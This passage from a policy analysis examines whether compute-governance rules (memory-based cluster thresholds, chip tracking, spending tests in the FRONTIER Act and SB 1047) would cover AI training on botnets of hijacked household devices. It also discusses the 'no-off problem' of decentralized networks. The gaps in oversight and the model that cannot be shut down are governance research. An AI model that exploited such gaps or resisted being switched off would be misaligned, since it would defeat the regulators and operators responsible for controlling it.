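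Alexander Long of Pluralis, the start-up behind Node0, believes that open networks would make AI safer overall. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that the model's design, training data and methods would be public in such a network, whereas companies with data centres keep them secret. Covenant-72B partly supports his argument, since anyone can calculate its training compute from the published settings. Long concedes that participants might be unable to switch off a dangerous model, because it would keep running as long as enough of them stayed online. He considers this the most serious long-term risk of his approach.

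His case for transparency assumes that people choose to join and can find out what they are joining. It doesn't apply to a botnet, whose operator publishes nothing and whose device owners don't know they are taking part.

### Proposed changes and household devices

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a paper from May 2026, examines whether developers could avoid oversight by spreading out their hardware. It recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and cluster thresholds based on memory as well as speed. *The Closing Window* (2026) also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that proved insufficient, it suggests allowing only smaller clusters, or asking internet providers or intelligence agencies to look for hidden training.

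Registering clusters by memory makes sense for servers, because a large model needs a lot of memory even if it trains slowly. Whether the rule would cover a botnet depends on how it defines a cluster. At 1 GB each, XCPE's 1.3 million boxes have 1.3 million GB of memory, about as much as 16,000 H100s with 80 GB each. If the rule added up memory across all locations, the botnet would be well above any sensible limit, but so would any company that remotely manages a million phones or televisions. If the machines had to be in one place on a fast network, each box would count separately and fall far below the limit. Under either definition, the hijacker would not register, and the owners would not know they had anything to register.

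Lowering the permitted size of a cluster would be even less practical. An H100 in normal use is about 40,000 times as fast as a TV box. A limit low enough to cover the box would also cover almost every phone, laptop and games console.

The other proposals were also designed with AI chips and data centres in mind.

| Proposal | What it would do about hijacked household devices |
|---|---|
| Tracking AI chips | Nothing, because the devices don't contain any |
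| Know-your-customer rules | Nothing about the devices, but they might identify someone who rents a central server |
| Export controls on fast memory and networking equipment | Nothing directly, since household devices are far below any likely limit |
| Forensic accounting | Little, since a hijacker buys neither chips nor electricity, though payments for access to a botnet may leave a trail |
| Internet providers looking for training traffic | Possibly something, but looking for infected devices is easier and also helps against other crimes |
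| Intelligence agencies looking for hidden training | Possibly something, mainly if a state were behind the botnet |

Making devices safer would do more than changing AI law. After the XCPE takedown, Google warned that operators in this criminal market quickly switch suppliers when one part of it is disrupted. It called for accountability among hardware makers and in the residential proxy industry. If devices were safer, fewer could be hijacked for any kind of misuse, including AI training, and no compute threshold would have to change.

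The spending test in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill, misses stolen computing, including a botnet's. Congress could close this gap by valuing computing at its market price, as SB 1047 did. The change would be a small improvement to a bill that is still under revision, though hijacked cameras alone would hardly justify it.

The EU may instead raise its threshold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and reviewing it regularly. The higher threshold would be even further out of a botnet's reach.

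### Unseen runs and uncovered runs

The law can still cover a training run that no regulator would see, so failing to detect the run does not mean the law has a loophole. Cash income that nobody declares is still taxable, and redefining income would not help the tax office find it. Similarly, California's law would cover a hijacker whose training run crossed its threshold, even if nobody in California knew about the run.

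An assessor can separate detection problems from gaps in the rules by imagining that the regulator has a complete and accurate record of the training run. If the rule would then apply, its wording is adequate and the regulator only has to find the botnet and its operator. If it still would not apply, the rule itself has a gap. For example, a threshold for computing clusters would not cover a hundred thousand separate cameras.
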